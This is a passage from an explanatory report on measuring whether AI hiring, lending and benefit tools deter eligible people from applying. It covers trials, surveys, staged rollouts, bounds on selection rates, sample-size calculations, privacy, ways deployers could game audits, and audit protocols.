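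A trial can also help explain why people stay away. The National Academies describe an experiment with older Americans who were eligible for food aid but didn't receive it. Information about how to apply raised participation by 5 percentage points, and information plus help with the application raised it by 12. The gain from information alone suggests that some people stayed away because they lacked knowledge or held a mistaken belief, and the extra gain from the help suggests that the burden of applying also kept some away.

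These results may not apply to people the organisers can't contact. In one study of an American tax credit, letters raised the claim rate by 8 to 9 percentage points among households that had filed a tax return before. Mailings raised it by at most one point in larger groups that included people who had never filed.

### Scoring people who did not apply

A low application rate matters more if the missing people would have done well. Researchers can find out only by assessing those people too, as in the British experiment where GPT scored every application whether or not the person who wrote it chose to compete.

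*Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) is another good model. All participants took a ten-question coding test before choosing whether to apply for an imaginary job or take a sure payment. Participants acting as recruiters then judged candidates drawn at random from the whole pool. Women were more willing to apply when their CV hid their gender and age, and the preference for hiding these details was stronger among people who did well on the test. The researchers could tell that the usual process was putting off good candidates only because they had test scores for everyone.

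In one experiment, researchers told every candidate that a recruiter would have turned them down, then asked again whether they would apply. Women's willingness to apply fell more after a rejection that couldn't have been due to their gender, presumably because it was harder to blame on prejudice. A trial that ended with the first application would have made hiding candidates' details look better for women than it was.

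An employer could recruit a sample of eligible people who hadn't applied and pay them to take its assessment. This costs more than a benchmark, and the results may be inaccurate if people try less hard when no job is at stake. The people who most dislike being recorded may also refuse to take part, so the sample could miss the group the employer wants to learn about.

### Asking people why they stayed away

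Surveys can reach people whom no employer or lender has on file, and they are the only method here that collects their reasons. But the questions need care. *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round* (Burleigh, 2026) reports on a survey of American jobseekers in which nearly 40% said they had quit a hiring round because it required an AI interview. That figure counts anyone who has ever quit over one, so it doesn't show that AI interviews drive away 40% of applicants. Someone who has had ten such invitations, with a 5% chance of turning down each, has about a 40% chance of having turned down at least one.

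Before mentioning AI, a better survey would ask people about the last job they considered, whether they applied, and, if not, what stopped them. It would also ask about jobs with no AI involved, to find out how many people decide not to apply for those. The answers would still depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Someone who thinks she lacked the qualifications may find it easier to blame the software.

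### Introducing a tool in stages

When randomising individuals isn't possible, an agency can introduce a tool at some sites before others. Researchers can then compare changes across the sites, as they did when Indiana automated its welfare offices county by county.

This method captures the combined effect of deterrence, abandonment and exclusion before a record is made, and it needs only counts that most agencies already keep. Its main weakness is that something else may have changed at the same sites. Perhaps managers chose the busiest offices first, or closed a reception desk on the day the software arrived. People may also apply at a neighbouring office instead, which exaggerates the loss at one site and makes the other look healthier than it should. Choosing at random which sites get the software first removes the influence of managers' preferences, but it doesn't separate the software's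 effect from that of a desk closed on the same day. It also works poorly with only three or four sites, where a single unusual one can decide the result.

### How much can be known without a trial

Even without any of these methods, simple arithmetic limits what the answer can be. Let *a* be a group's application rate, *s* its selection rate and *u* the share of its non-applicants whom the employer would have selected. If everyone eligible applied, the group's selection rate would be:

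*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

In the opening example, 240 of 1,000 eligible women applied and the employer selected 60 of them, so *a* is 0.24 and *s* is 0.25. The formula becomes 0.06 + 0.76*u*. Nobody knows *u*, but it must be between 0 and 1.

| If the non-applicants had applied | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None would have succeeded | 6% | 10% |
| They would have done as well as the applicants | 25% | 25% |
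| All would have succeeded | 82% | 70% |

*Men's figures assume that 400 of 1,000 applied and the employer selected 100.*

The women's rate is therefore between 6% and 82%. If the auditor assumes that non-applicants are no stronger than applicants, the women's rate is between 6% and 25% and the men's is between 10% and 25%. These ranges overlap so much that the auditor can't tell which group would do better. The ranges are wide because the applicant file contains little information about people who didn't apply.

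The assumption that narrows the range also needs evidence. It holds that people with better prospects are more likely to apply because they have more reason to. But in the Philippine trial, the applicants who avoided the AI interviewer scored slightly higher on later tests, and Boring and colleagues found that stronger candidates cared more about hiding their gender and age.

A small sample of non-applicants is much more useful than an assumption. Suppose the employer assesses 100 randomly chosen women who didn't apply, and 20 of them meet the standard. Then *u* is 20%, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and the women's overall rate is between 15% and 27%, a range of 12 points instead of 76.

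An auditor can measure a tool's effect without knowing about every non-applicant. Suppose a trial shows one advertisement to 1,000 eligible women and another, which mentions the tool, to 1,000 more. The employer selects 100 from the first group and 60 from the second, by the same standard. The tool has reduced women's access rate from 10% to 6%, whatever the qualifications of the women who wouldn't have applied in either case.

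### How many people a trial needs

Whether an employer can run such a trial depends mostly on the size of the effect. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, which they call 80% power. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is about:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two application or completion rates. In the GPT experiment, women's applications fell from 33.4% to 28.8%. The two terms in brackets add up to 0.4275 and the squared difference is 0.002116, so a trial would need about 1,600 women in each group. Irlenbusch and colleagues could use about 590 women in total because each one decided under every kind of evaluator, which removes much of the variation between people. Employers can rarely test every kind of evaluator on the same applicants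 for a real job.

| What the trial is trying to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Completion falls from 85% to 40%, as when a recorded interview replaced a click | About 14 |
| Completion falls from 68% to 40%, the gap between live and recorded interviews | About 50 |
| Applications fall from 33.4% to 28.8% | About 1,600 |
| Completion falls from 43% to 40% | About 4,200 |
| Applications fall from 5% to 4.3% of those who see an advertisement | About 14,000 |
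| Women's applications fall by 1.4 points more than men's | About 34,000 |

The last row is the difference that Irlenbusch and colleagues reported between women and men. Measuring it takes about 136,000 people across four groups, women and men with each kind of evaluator. The total is so large partly because 1.4 points is less than a third of 4.6, and the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. The calculation also uses four uncertain rates instead of two, which doubles the sample needed.

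A medium-sized employer could find out within weeks whether a recorded interview is driving away half its applicants, but it is unlikely to learn whether a notice about AI puts off slightly more women than men. Even the Philippine trial, in which Jabarian and Henkel worked with a firm that recruits for many companies, had only about half the people needed to detect a difference that small.

Vendors and job platforms are better placed to run such trials, since they handle applications for many employers at once and can keep the process the same for everyone. Platforms can also see who read an advertisement and didn't apply. But a vendor has little reason to publish evidence that its product drives people away. Regulators could require trials as a condition of selling a tool, and public agencies can run them when introducing their own tools. A single employer could still ask its vendor to pool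 its results with those of other clients, if the jobs are similar.

### Privacy, and the ethics of putting people off

Measuring who is missing involves gathering information about people who decided not to provide it. If someone abandons a benefit claim because she fears the agency, she would have good reason to object to it keeping her half-finished form to study why she left. For most purposes, an agency needs only totals, such as how many people left the form at each page, and can delete the rest.

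Comparing groups requires data on who belongs to each group, not just totals. An organisation that doesn't want to ask people their race or sex can infer them from other data, but the results may be too vague to use. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) calculates the full range of disparities consistent with such data. In a lending example that inferred group membership from location and income, the ranges were quite wide. A wide range can still be informative if the same group is worse off across all of it.

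An auditor who has demographic data for only some people should also check how much the gaps affect the audit. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tests this by removing race and sex labels from complete data. An audit's recommendations can vary even when every label is present, for example because model training involves random choices. If the auditor publishes the size of that variation, readers can judge whether missing labels made the recommendations less stable.

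Trials raise a different concern, because they may put off someone who would have got the job. University researchers need approval from an ethics board, which Avery and colleagues had, but a company testing its own recruitment often doesn't need it. Vecchione and colleagues note that research ethics may limit experiments to stages where they are unlikely to do serious harm. For instance, an extra CV takes up little of an employer's time, but a tester who attends an interview may displace a real candidate.

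The fairest trial usually starts from what the employer already does. If all applicants currently have to record an interview, the employer can offer a random group a live one, so that nobody is worse off. An employer introducing a new tool can count the people who drop out, then invite them to continue by another route. It can also decide in advance to stop the trial if too many drop out. With benefits, where a missed claim can mean going without food, an agency should test removing obstacles instead of adding them. If it has already decided to introduce a tool everywhere, doing so in a random order adds no harm.

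### How a deployer could game the results

An employer that knows an auditor will examine its application rate could easily raise it by advertising to people with no chance of getting the job. Women's applications might double without the employer hiring any more women. The access rate would not improve, which is one reason to report it alongside the other two rates.

*Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models a firm that screens applicants with software, then gives those who pass an accurate but burdensome test, such as a trial period. For each group, the firm publishes the share of people passing the screen who turn out to be qualified. Candidates apply only if their group's share is at least the ratio of the test's burden to the job's value.

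Suppose the burden is 65% of the job's value, and 40 of 100 women are qualified. One version of the software would pass 40 women, 24 of them qualified. The firm publishes that share, 60%, and no woman applies because it is below 65%. Another version would pass 20 women, 14 of them qualified. The published share is then 70%, and all the women apply. Both versions classify 68 of the 100 women correctly, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would think them equally good.

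Horowitz and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a firm can decide in this way whether each group applies. They propose constraining the software so that the order in which groups become willing to apply depends only on how many of their members are qualified. Real jobseekers don't all read the same statistic or respond to it the same way, and the researchers tested their method on simulated behaviour. But the model is a useful warning that publishing more information about a tool won't necessarily protect applicants if the firm also controls what that information will be.

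Each of the methods above has its own weak point.

| Method | How a deployer could make the result look better | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Population benchmark | Add requirements that shrink the eligible group | Use the qualifications of people who already do the job well |
| Log of abandoned applications | Start counting after the page where people leave | Count from the first click or the invitation |
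| Trial | Pick easy vacancies, or stop when the numbers look good | Register the vacancies, sample size and measures in advance |
| Scoring non-applicants | Recruit them from among past applicants | Let the auditor recruit them |
| Survey | Question only visitors to its own website | Sample the wider population |
| Introduction in stages | Advertise more at the sites that get the tool first | Draw the order by lot and record all advertising |

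### A protocol for a deployer

1. Before introducing the tool, write down the real requirements for the job, loan or benefit. Estimate how many people in each group meet them, and keep a note of the source.
2. Count people at every step from the first click or invitation to the decision. Ask optional questions about group membership early, and delete the other details of people who don't finish.
3. Introduce the tool at random across applicants, vacancies or sites. Work out beforehand how large an effect the trial could detect, and join with other users of the tool if that isn't good enough.
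4. Calculate the application rate, selection rate and access rate for each group, with and without the tool. Include everyone invited, whether or not they finished.
5. If a group is missing, ask a sample of eligible people who didn't apply what stopped them, and pay some of them to take the assessment.
6. Choose a remedy that fits the reason. Correct a false belief with information, make a burdensome step easier, and repair the tool if people's fears about it are justified. Then test the remedy in the same way as the tool.

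### A protocol for an outside auditor

1. Find out where the records begin and list every earlier point at which someone could have left. Go through the process as an applicant would, including with a screen reader.
2. Compare the people in the file with official statistics, and look for groups that are absent altogether. Ask whether anyone removed them from the data.
3. Ask the deployer for its invitations and website logs, and recalculate the impact ratio from the earliest point they cover.
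4. If the deployer won't share them, look for evidence it doesn't control. Volunteers can record their own applications, including those they give up on, and community groups may reach people who would not answer a company's survey. For mortgages, public data allow comparisons with other lenders, and paired testers can reveal how staff treat people who only ask about a loan.
5. Calculate the range of possible results for the missing people before making any assumptions about them. Then state each assumption that narrows it, and the evidence for that assumption.
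6. Report separately how the tool treats applicants and how many eligible people it reaches. If the data can't answer the second question, write that in the summary, next to the impact ratio.
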